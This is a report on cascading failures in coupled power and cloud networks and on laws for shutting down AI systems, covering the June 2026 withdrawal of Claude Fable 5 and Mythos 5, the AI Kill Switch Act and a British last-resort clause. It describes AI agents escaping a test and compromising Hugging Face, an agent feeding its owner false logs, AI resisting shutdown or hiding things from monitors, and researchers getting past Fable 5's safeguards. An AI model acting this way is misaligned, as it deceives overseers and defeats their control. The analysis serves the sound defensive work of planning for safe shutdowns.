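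Networks with a few highly connected hubs normally withstand random failures, because most failures hit minor nodes. Buldyrev and colleagues found that this advantage reverses when two such networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may depend on a minor node in the other. AWS's October 2025 outage was somewhat similar, since a large part of a region's services depended on one address record.

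### What happens when the coupling is weaker

In most real networks, some nodes have their own backup and don't depend on another network. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) model this in *Interdependent networks* by letting only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other. The networks still collapse abruptly when the coupling is strong, but they decline gradually when it is weak.

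Suppose that every node in network B depends on network A, but only some of A's nodes depend on B, and that the two networks have the same mean degree. The collapse is abrupt if more than about 20.8% of A's nodes depend on B. If fewer do, failures still pass back and forth, but the collapse is gradual. At that threshold, with a mean degree of 4, A can lose about 54% of its nodes before B stops working altogether, compared with 39% when all of A's nodes depend on B.

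The fraction of a network that depends on another network can grow during an outage. A phone mast with a four-hour battery becomes completely dependent on the grid after four hours without power. A shutdown could therefore start in the gradual regime and move into the abrupt one as batteries and fuel run out, although Parshani and colleagues did not model this.

Infrastructure is spread over land and most of its links are short, so a grid of squares (a lattice) may resemble it better than a random network does. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) found that two coupled lattices collapse abruptly however weak the coupling is. A single lattice survives until about 41% of its nodes have failed, but two fully coupled lattices survive only until about 17% have failed. A planner therefore can't treat the 20.8% figure as a safe limit for a real power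 grid.

### When a connection reduces the risk

In these models a connection can only do harm, because it passes on only failures. Real communications links also let grid operators see an overload coming and act on it. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, tested whether this changes the result.

Korkali and colleagues paired a model of the Polish grid, which has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines and transformers, with a communications network of nearly the same layout. When a line fails, its power shifts to parallel routes, which may then overload, so the next failure can be hundreds of miles away. In the topological model, which considers only the connections between nodes, failures spread to neighbouring nodes and to their partners in the other network. The communications network let a control centre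 cut generation or disconnect customers to relieve overloaded lines. The researchers then made 5% of nodes fail at random, a thousand times for each setting, and measured how often the grid could still serve at least half of its demand.

The effect of adding connections depended on what happened when one side failed:

| Assumption | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|
| Failures pass between partners, and the connections have no useful function | More fragile |
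| A failed communications node shuts down the generators and customers at its location | More fragile |
| Communications nodes always keep working, thanks to batteries | More robust |
| Communications nodes may fail, and are likelier to where more customers have lost power | More robust |

Two assumptions explain the disagreement. In the models where coupling helps, the control centre can stop a cascade while it is still small, and a power station that loses its communications link keeps running on local controls, although the control centre can no longer monitor it. Korkali and colleagues regard the second row as extreme for power grids, which engineers design to avoid it. They add that communications failures in Italy in 2003 reportedly slowed restoration and so prolonged the blackout, whereas the topological models imply that coupling makes a blackout spread further.

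The second row is less extreme outside the grid. In Denmark, for example, losing Supeo's information service was enough to stop the trains. To know which row applies to a dependant, officials would have to ask whether it can operate safely without the cloud.

Korkali and colleagues assume that the control centre chooses its actions well. An AI emergency could also remove the centre's benefit, because a rogue AI that had compromised it could spread harm through the same links. Operators might then want to cut those links and leave each site to its local controls, but only where those controls can work without the centre.

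Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, also found that the equations governing power flow are essential. Their control policy first identifies the unavoidable failures, then redistributes power so that every communications node still connected has enough to run and no line overloads. In many of their simulations, this saved nearly as much as the best possible policy. Spain's operators followed a similar principle when they chose where to send power first.

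### Losses across whole sectors

Network models follow individual nodes, which is more detail than most officials would have in an emergency. The inoperability input-output model works with whole sectors. Haimes and Jiang developed it in 2001 from the economist Wassily Leontief's tables of what industries buy from one another. Orsi and Santos (2009), in *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia*, give it as:

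q = A\*q + c\*

Here q lists each sector's inoperability, the share of its normal output it fails to deliver. The direct damage is c\*, and A\* is a table of dependencies. An entry of 0.3 in the row for hospitals and the column for cloud means that hospitals lose 0.3 times the share of output that the cloud loses.

Consider an illustrative shutdown that removes half of a region's cloud service. Suppose that the cloud loses 0.1 of any power loss, power loses 0.05 of any cloud loss, and hospitals lose 0.3 of any cloud loss and 0.6 of any power loss. The equations are:

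- cloud = 0.5 + 0.1 × power
- power = 0.05 × cloud
- hospitals = 0.3 × cloud + 0.6 × power

*Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) sets the model out as a repeated calculation, in which each round uses the losses from the round before.

| Round | Cloud | Power | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Settled | 50.3% | 2.5% | 16.6% |

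About 15.1 points of the hospitals' loss come directly from the cloud, and 1.5 points come through the power supply. The loop between cloud and power adds little because each depends only weakly on the other. The strengths of the two dependencies multiply to 0.005, so each trip around the loop adds only 0.5% of the loss before it.

The model is linear, so doubling the direct damage doubles every result. If the shutdown removed all of the cloud service, the model would give the cloud's loss as an impossible 100.5%. The model also has no threshold like the one in the coupled networks, so it can't show when one further loss would bring down everything.

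Averages can also hide how losses are distributed. A 30% loss for hospitals could mean that every hospital does 70% of its usual work, or that three in ten close and the others must take their patients. The second case is probably much worse for patients in an emergency. In the CrowdStrike outage, some hospitals lost more than others.

### Adding time, buffers and fallback

The static model gives the final losses but not when they occur. It assigns the same loss to a hospital with a week's supply of everything as to one with none. Any fallback has to be included in the dependency figure, as if staff could use it immediately and indefinitely.

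A dynamic version, which Orsi and Santos credit to Lian and Haimes, adds a table of recovery rates, K:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[A\*q(t) + c\*(t) − q(t)]

The bracket is the gap between a sector's present loss and the loss that its suppliers' current state implies. The sector closes a fraction of that gap in each period. Suppose the cloud and power losses in the worked case reach their final levels at once and hospitals close a tenth of their gap each hour. Hospital output would be down 1.7% after one hour, 9.4% after eight and 15.3% after a day. If the cloud and power then returned to normal, the hospitals' remaining loss would shrink by a tenth every hour.

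Recovery can take much longer than the original disturbance. Orsi and Santos simulated a four-week pandemic in Virginia in which 15% of people fell ill. All sectors took 63 days after the pandemic ended to get back close to normal.

The dynamic equation uses the same rate for decline and recovery, though the two can differ greatly. Staff in Daejeon switched off their building in three and a half hours, but the last system returned after 95 days. In the equation, hospitals also start to lose output in the first hour, so it still has no true buffer.

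Suppose half of the cloud stops at 9 am and the hospital has a buffer of eight hours' worth of local records, printed lists and generator fuel. Its loss stays near zero until 5 pm, then rises to the 16.6% from the static calculation. If the cloud returns at 3 pm, the hospital has lost almost nothing, although staff have a backlog of notes to enter. If the cloud returns at 5 am the next day, the hospital has worked for twelve hours at a 16.6% loss, which equals about two hours of complete closure. Without the buffer, the loss would equal 3.3 hours.

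The same buffer prevents all of the loss from a six-hour stop but only 40% of the loss from a twenty-hour one. It can also run out over several stops. If the cloud returns at 3 pm and an engineer has to stop it again at 4 pm, the hospital may have only two hours of buffer left, unless it used the hour in between to update its records and refuel.

Unlike a buffer, a fallback helps the customer only after an initial period of loss. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) includes this delay in a model of insurers' losses when a cloud provider fails. The customer bears the full loss until its backup plan starts, a reduced loss until the cloud returns, and then a loss that falls steadily to zero as it restores data and restarts its software.

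Suppose an outage lasts 12 hours and the customer then needs 6 hours to recover. Without a backup plan, the customer loses the equivalent of 15 hours' business, 12 during the outage and 3 during the recovery. If a plan starts after 4 hours and halves the loss from then on, the total falls to 9.5 hours. A plan that takes 13 hours to start would not help here, because a backup plan helps only if the outage lasts long enough for the customer to start it.

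Lopez and Nkameni distinguish isolated failures from failures that hit all of a provider's customers at once. A forced shutdown would be closer to the second kind. They built a mathematical model partly because insurers have little data on cyber losses.

### Recent models that include data centres

SPARC, published by Shreedhar and colleagues in October 2026, is the most detailed recent attempt to connect a real power grid to buildings that house internet equipment. It maps 20,085 high-voltage substations in Europe and 552 buildings that house internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other. For most of these buildings, no one publishes which substation supplies them, so the map lists the three nearest to each building as candidates.

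Shreedhar and colleagues checked the map against independent records. It included 353 of the 360 substations that the Dutch grid operator lists. The Netherlands also has a public record of which substations feed which buildings, and the candidate substations included the correct one for 58 of 61 buildings. Three substations drawn at random from the surrounding area would have included it about a quarter of the time. The accuracy outside the Netherlands is untested.

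They then simulated the loss of the 5% of substations most central to the grid. This directly cut power to only 0.1% of exchange sites, but it also split the grid into 646 islands. Whether an island keeps its power depends on its supply and demand at that moment, so they tried two rules. If only the largest island survives, 51.7% of exchange sites lose power. If every island with enough power stations to meet its load survives, 14.6% lose power, or 8.8% if islands can also cut off half of their load. Italy's collapse in 2003 fits the first rule, while the European grid's 2006 split into three islands, which all kept running, fits the second. A model without live data on generation can't predict which rule will apply.

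Backup fuel determines whether a building that loses power also goes offline. If every building has the 12 hours of fuel that the industry standard requires, the simulated event takes no exchange sites offline before hour 12 and 51.7% of them after it. If half of the buildings have only batteries, a two-hour event takes about 26% offline. Increasing the fuel from 12 to 48 hours helps only in blackouts that last between 12 and 48 hours.

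Shreedhar and colleagues tested their model against the Iberian blackout. Assuming 12 hours of backup fuel, the model predicted that all 13 exchanges operating only in Spain would go offline, since the grid took 16 hours to return. But eight operators kept their Iberian data centres running because they had more fuel or local power returned earlier. Traffic at four large exchanges still fell by 33% to 70%, perhaps because users had no electricity, and the model underestimated this loss.

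Traffic rerouted from a failed site can move to another site that has also failed. In real routing experiments, most of a failed site's traffic moved to nearby sites. If Amsterdam, Paris, Warsaw and Madrid lost power together, between 7% and 40% of the addresses that each serves would first move to another of the four. The same shutdown order or grid failure may similarly have stopped a cloud customer's fallback region.

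Other models study the reverse link, from data centres to the grid. Du, Ardiles-Cruze and Mohammadi (2026), in *Evaluating Grid Resilience in the Era of Ever-Increasing Data Centers*, added a data centre to a standard test grid with 30 connection points. As the data centre grew, substantially more demand went unmet when transmission lines were short of capacity. Concentrating the same total consumption into particular hours increased unmet demand by a further 34.4%. These results come from a small artificial grid, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

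Engineers also need models of how a single data centre reacts to a fault. The most detailed simulate what happens within one cycle of the current. In *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026), a simulated data centre that successfully rides through a fault still suddenly stops drawing most of its power from the grid, then resumes in a controlled way. The effect on the grid could therefore be abrupt even if the site's equipment works exactly as its owner intended.

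The paper also notes that a leading set of generic data centre models from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has not yet been validated against measurements. *Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers* (2026) assesses four open models on 41 points, which helps engineers choose between them but doesn't replace a test against a real event. To help close that gap, *Dynamic Load Model for Data Centers with Pattern-Consistent Calibration* (2026) presents a model that others can fit to a particular site's operating data. The model includes rules for when a site disconnects and reconnects.

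*Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) simulates storms based on records of past outages and finds no sudden collapse. Communications equipment failures rose roughly in proportion to the number of damaged substations. However, the simulation assumes conditions that keep cascades limited, so it is weak evidence that cascades always stay small.

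### What models can settle about order and isolation

The firmest result from these models concerns isolation. In the inoperability model, stopping 5% of the cloud instead of 50% cuts every dependant's loss to a tenth, whatever the dependency figures are. Hospitals in the worked case would lose 1.7% instead of 16.6%. Officials can therefore prefer a narrower stop without knowing exactly who depends on the region. The proportion holds only if the isolated 5% contains nothing that the rest needs, so it would fail if that part included the region's sign-in service. The model's average likewise does not distinguish a hub from any other node.

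Moving dependants to substitutes before the shutdown also helps. If the hospitals in the worked case had a complete substitute for the cloud, their loss would fall from 16.6% to 1.5%, with the remaining loss coming entirely through the power supply. Protecting the grid is also worthwhile, because a shutdown abrupt enough to directly remove 10% of the power supply would raise the hospitals' loss from 16.6% to 22.9%.

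The models are less useful for choosing the order of shutdown steps. In the coupled-network models, the same nodes survive whatever order the others fail in, and the static inoperability model has no sequence of events. In practice, order matters because people act between steps and buffers run down. Only models that include time can be used to compare, for example, giving hospitals an hour's warning with cutting the AI's network links an hour earlier. That comparison also requires an estimate of the harm the AI would do in that hour, which none of these models provides.

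The best preparations depend on the kind of event. Shreedhar and colleagues calculated which ten substations an operator should equip with backup power. Against an attacker who disables ten substations, the best ten cut the loss by 72%. The best ten for one threat gave between 0% and 72% of the possible protection against another, while a compromise set gave 62% to 81% against each. Similarly, the best preparations for closing one data centre might not be the best for withdrawing a model everywhere.

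### The missing dependency data

The figures in the worked case are invented, because measurements of how much hospitals depend on a particular cloud region do not seem to exist. The results are very sensitive to these figures. Hospitals' total loss would be 6.5% if they lost 0.1 of any cloud loss, instead of 0.3, and 31.7% if they lost 0.6. Without measurements, a planner would have to guess whether a shutdown would be a nuisance or a regional emergency.

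Economic data can't easily fill the gap. Input-output models rely on tables of what sectors spend, and spending is as poor a guide to dependence as cloud market share. In *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods*, Sprintson and Oughton (2026) applied three such models to three American blackouts, which are far better documented than any cloud shutdown. The estimated loss could shift by up to 52.8% of the average depending on whether the size of the blackout was measured by customers cut off, electricity not delivered or satellite images of lights. They also cite research showing that these models tend to overestimate losses because the models assume customers can't switch suppliers or make up lost production later.

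Modellers can use a range of values when they don't know how strongly one network depends on another. *C-SWIM* (2026), a model of losses from a severe solar storm, treats each sector's dependence on satellites as a distribution of possible values and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. The same method would show officials which uncertain dependencies affect the result most, and so which to investigate first. It can't reveal a dependency that nobody listed, such as South Korean banks' reliance on a government identity check.

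Neither cloud providers nor dependants can see the whole chain of dependencies between them, so collecting the missing data would take a survey of both, ideally followed by tests in which dependants disconnect from the service. The most useful figure would probably be how many hours each dependant can run without the service, because it shows which dependants a shutdown will harm first, even if nobody can say how badly.

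## Government powers to order an AI shutdown

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The government probably had no figures on how long Anthropic's customers could manage without its models. Although the order closed no buildings and cut no power, it was apparently the first time a government had made a developer switch off an AI model already on general sale, so it is the best evidence of what a shutdown order does to customers.

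### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

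Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a company source who said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the government had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

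The letter used export controls to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its status page announced the suspension three and a half hours after the letter, at about 8:50 pm according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Customers seem to have had no earlier warning.

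Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the government has neither published the letter nor stated its legal basis. An export rule was also poorly suited to the danger, because it distinguishes people by nationality and the Amazon researchers' method would presumably have worked for anyone. Americans lost access to the models too, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

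### Moving customers to older models

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and most customers fell back to one of them. According to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, new sessions in Claude products ran on the customer's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, while sessions already using Fable 5 ended with an error. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its coding assistant, and kept all the other Claude models. AWS revoked access to both withdrawn models in every region at Anthropic's request and told customers they could keep using the rest, according to its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

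Software that requested Fable 5 by name got an error instead of a substitute model. Someone using a chat window can switch models in a minute, but a program without instructions for choosing another model fails until someone changes its settings. According to Claude Marketplaces, some developer kits included code that switched to another model when Fable 5 refused a request, but programs that called the model directly needed their own code to handle refusals. Customers who had prepared for refusals probably also recovered faster from the withdrawal.

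The fallback, an older model called Opus 4.8, may have been overloaded by a sudden rush of customers. IsDown (2026) logged elevated errors on it starting 73 minutes after the suspension notice. IsDown recorded no cause, and several Claude models had errors that week, so this could be a coincidence.

### Essential services

No published report seems to describe a hospital, utility or other essential service that stopped because of the withdrawal. The British MP Alistair Carns wrote that evening that British hospitals had been piloting the model (CXM, 2026), but patients do not normally depend on a pilot. Forrester's *Total Recall* reports that most large companies had not yet meaningfully integrated the models because the models were so new.

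Cyber defence came closest to being an exception. Cyber Security News reports that defenders of critical infrastructure lost their most advanced tool for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had earlier given a preview version of Mythos to about 200 vetted organisations, and some of them kept it as a fallback, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Techzine points out that the order did not explicitly mention the preview. The EU's cybersecurity agency had been invited to join the preview programme but learned that it would not get access. Whether a defender had a fallback therefore seems to have depended on the wording of the export order and where the defender was based, and very little on what it was protecting.

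The mild consequences are weak evidence about the effects of future orders, because few customers can come to depend on a model in three days. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would be a much harder test. Anthropic reportedly has over 300,000 business customers, and European firms were unsettled that a foreign government could cut them off "with no warning and no appeal", according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Steptoe concluded that a firm should not let anything critical depend on a single model.

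### The staged return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

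Anthropic had also changed the safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards.

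Perez calls this a structured reopening, conditioned on evidence, which current rules on stopping AI almost entirely lack. But the two sides negotiated the conditions as they went. The stop lasted 19 days, but on 12 June customers could not know whether Fable 5 would be gone for a day or a year, and they needed to know that to choose a fallback. If rebuilding a program around a rival's model takes two weeks, the work helps only if the stop lasts longer than that.

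Customers still cannot read the rules for the next shutdown. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for advanced models. According to Perez, the order does not establish who may halt a model already in use, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory approval before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Perez adds that OpenAI delayed a model in June at the government's request under voluntary agreements, though it protested.

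### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government explicit power to stop an AI. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. Congress had not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI by early October, when Perez was writing.

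The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It would bind companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security would review both definitions every year. The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means any of the following outside structured testing:

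- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- The AI conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) without permission.

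Only the second item requires harm. A coding assistant that switched off a safety check to finish its task would arguably meet the fourth, so the Secretary would have wide discretion. But the incident must already have happened. The bill probably would not have covered the June order, because the government was worried about what people might do with Fable 5, and the model had not pursued a goal of its own.

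The exception for testing is also unclear. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu's office presents the bill partly as a response to that incident. The bill mainly exempts red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, or that the whole incident was still a test.

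The bill distinguishes what the Secretary must require from what the Secretary must only think about.

| Matter | Status in the bill |
|---|---|
| Ability to stop the model answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down | The Secretary must require it |
| Reporting a covered incident within 15 days | The Secretary must require it |
| Ability to slow the model down, limit its computing or disable one capability | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
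| Ability to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
| Risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure | The Secretary must consider it when writing the rules |
| Telling operators and users about an emergency order | The company must do it, as far as practicable |
| When a stopped system may return | No provision |

Keeping an earlier version of the model available, the fallback that worked in June, is thus only something for the Secretary to consider. A developer could delete its old models with each new release and still fully comply with the compulsory rules, and a shutdown order would then leave its customers with no earlier version to fall back on.

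The Secretary must consider critical infrastructure when writing the annual rules, but the section on emergency orders does not repeat this duty. An order has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which describes the danger from the AI. The Secretary could therefore lawfully issue an order without asking which hospitals or utilities use the model. The Secretary might well ask anyway, since the bill has the Secretary act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose job is to protect such organisations. A short amendment could require the Secretary to ask.

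After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, tell its operators and users about the order and how it might affect each of them, and confirm that it had complied. But the company can notify only its direct customers, so hospitals that use Claude through a software supplier's product would have to hear from the supplier.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The request would not pause the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, and the court could presumably pause the order. The bill gives customers none of these rights, even if they lose more from the order than the developer does.

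A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary must give the company notice and the chance of a hearing.

### The British last-resort power

British lawmakers have proposed a power that would also cover buildings. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled it as an amendment to the government's cybersecurity bill, with the support of eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives. The House of Commons had not yet considered it in early June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, which appears in UK Parliament's list of amendments, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)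 Bill* (2026).

The clause would let the government make regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or a widely used AI system. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks include large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services.

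Closing a shared data centre could cause that kind of disruption too, but the clause does not require the minister to compare it with the disruption the closure is meant to prevent. If an AI broke into the systems of three water companies from a building that also hosted software for forty hospitals, the minister could order the building to close without finding out that the hospitals relied on it.

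The clause is stronger on preparation. The regulations would have to make data centre operators and AI providers install the equipment they need to obey a direction, provide secure communication channels for the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. Colonial Pipeline's weak preparation for a manual restart and Spain's failed black starts suggest that mandatory exercises are worthwhile. The drafters could also require that the channels not depend on the site being shut down. The exercises need only show that an operator can receive and carry out a direction safely, so an operator could pass without testing how a shutdown affects its tenants.

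Before resuming operations, the operator or provider would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. The clause does not specify who would check this work. It also applies to the operator as a whole, so a hospital's servers might have to stay off until investigators had finished examining an unrelated tenant's AI. A rule that let each tenant resume separately would avoid this, provided someone had confirmed that the AI had not spread to that tenant's machines.

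The Lords version extends the duties from data centre operators to AI providers and adds prison sentences of up to two years for breaching them. Officials who reasonably believe that a breach has happened or is about to happen could close premises or turn systems off themselves. They would have to give the operator written reasons afterwards, and the High Court could then cancel the measures or order compensation. Neither the American bill nor the June order offered compensation. But here too, the clause lets only the operator or provider apply to the court, not the tenants.

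The UK government rejected the call for a "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). British officials cannot close a data centre in Ohio, so this is a good objection to the idea that a minister could stop AI in general. It is a weaker objection to this clause, which concerns a particular site or system. A minister could close a British building from which an AI was attacking a hospital, and could direct a provider with British staff to stop serving British users. The Lords can pass amendments that the government opposes, but the Commons can remove them.

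Baroness Kidron proposed another amendment that might help dependants more. The bill regulates data centres above certain sizes, measured in megawatts. Her amendment would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, bring a smaller one under the bill if an incident there would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life, taking into account its customers and its links to essential services. To use that power, Ofcom would have to find out who depends on each site, and a minister deciding whether to close one would want the same information.

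### California and the laws already in force

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order in September 2026 calling for recommendations on AI oversight, and five days later he named four experts to advise on them. The proposals then under consideration included placing independent assessors inside AI companies and requiring the companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The announcement focused on whether a developer can reliably stop its model, and did not cover notice to customers or conditions for restart. A Californian rule could have wide effects because several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in the state.

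Existing laws have similar gaps. Perez surveyed forty instruments on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping an AI, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar, but halting a system safely can still severely disrupt the business that relied on it.

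More legal authority would solve only part of the problem. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact proportions may not be accurate. The result for agents fits the scenario in which a company wants to stop an agent but does not know which credentials the agent holds.

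### Why US officials could not quickly cut the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could cut an AI's electricity both quickly and legally. If the private firms involved refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order, which Colgan and colleagues think would work against an unwilling data centre operator but take time. They describe the powers to compel internet carriers as ill-suited, untested or both.

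The statutes that let governments intervene in the power supply mostly deal with shortages. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Secretary order temporary connections, generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency. Congress wrote it to get power to people who need it, so it would be an awkward basis for cutting off one customer. The disconnection rule in Texas Senate Bill 6 has the same limitation because it is meant for rationing.

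A judge would also want evidence. Colgan and colleagues list four situations in which officials might need to cut the power: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the company's own monitoring and credentials against it, or people don't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could bring about any of these by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. In the paper's scenario, the agent sends its owner false logs, so the owner, the most obvious witness, would honestly tell the court that nothing was wrong. Officials would have to build their case from the victims' records, which could take days.

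Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act would be little help in their scenario, because the Secretary could determine that a covered incident had occurred and still have nobody to give a useful order to. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent would probably earn less than $500 million from AI, so the bill would not cover it. The original developer might be covered but has no control over the adapted copy. The building's owner and the electricity utility would be covered only if they also sold advanced AI. The British clause suits this scenario better because it covers the building and requires the equipment and practice needed to close it.

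Some legal delays protect bystanders. If a utility could lawfully disconnect a large customer within minutes on an official's word, a mistaken or forged order could cut off a customer just as quickly. A sudden cut could also raise the voltage enough to disconnect neighbouring data centres, as the first wave of lost load did in Virginia in July 2026. Any authority to order faster shutdowns would therefore need a way to confirm that an order is genuine and a duty to tell the grid operator first.

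### Warning, delay and restart

The dependants' position under each instrument comes down to who warns them, who can delay the stop and who decides on the restart.

| Instrument | Who warns dependants | Who may delay the stop | Who decides on restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | The developer and resellers, as access ended | Nobody had a formal right; Anthropic took a few hours to comply | The Commerce Department, after negotiation |
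| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, once it has the order | Nobody, unless a court pauses the order | Not settled |
| British last-resort clause | Nobody | Nobody; the High Court can cancel some measures afterwards | Not settled, though the operator must first report and fix the cause |

It makes sense to keep a shutdown order in force against the AI itself during an appeal. Under the American bill, a petition could take a week from the order to the decision, which is too long to let a dangerous system run because its developer disagreed. But dependants may need time to prepare. A hospital might need two hours to print its records, and a grid operator five minutes to switch off capacitor banks. An order could take effect on the AI's accounts and network links at once and on the shared building a little later. In between, a few named bodies, such as the grid operator and the health service,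 could ask for a short hold.

A right to delay a shutdown could be abused. A company could persuade a friendly agency to request a delay, and an AI that had compromised a grid operator's email could request one itself. A law could limit these risks by allowing only one delay of fixed length and requiring the request to come through a channel tested in advance. The official who ordered the shutdown would also need the power to overrule the delay if the AI was about to cause deaths. This would give the official discretion in the worst cases, but someone would at least have to hear from those who depend on the AI before the shutdown.

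The lack of a restart rule probably matters more for dependent infrastructure than the lack of warning, because longer shutdowns do much more harm. A government could require every order to expire after a fixed period, such as seven days, unless an official renewed it and published the reasons. The developer would have a date to work towards, and its customers could decide whether to wait.

### Rules that make dependants prepare

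Financial regulation does more than AI law to make customers plan for the loss of a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, test their continuity plans at least once a year, and have an exit strategy for any outside service that supports a critical or important function. Officials could use the registers to identify which banks rely directly on a given cloud provider, but they don't have this information for hospitals.

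DORA also lets a national supervisor, as a last resort, make a bank suspend its use of a critical supplier whose risks remain unresolved. The supervisor must first consider whether the suspension would endanger the bank's operations, and must give the bank time to carry out its exit strategy. Supervisors have months for this because they are dealing with a badly run supplier. An official facing a dangerous AI would not have months, but could still be required to consider how a shutdown would affect the services that depend on the AI, even if the decision had to be made within an hour.

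The UK regime for critical third parties, which began covering four cloud providers in July 2026, puts the duties on the supplier. A designated company must test how its important services would cope with severe disruption, tell affected financial firms as well as regulators about serious incidents, and plan for an orderly end to its services. A cloud provider that had met these duties would have a list of its financial customers and a way to reach them when a shutdown order arrived.

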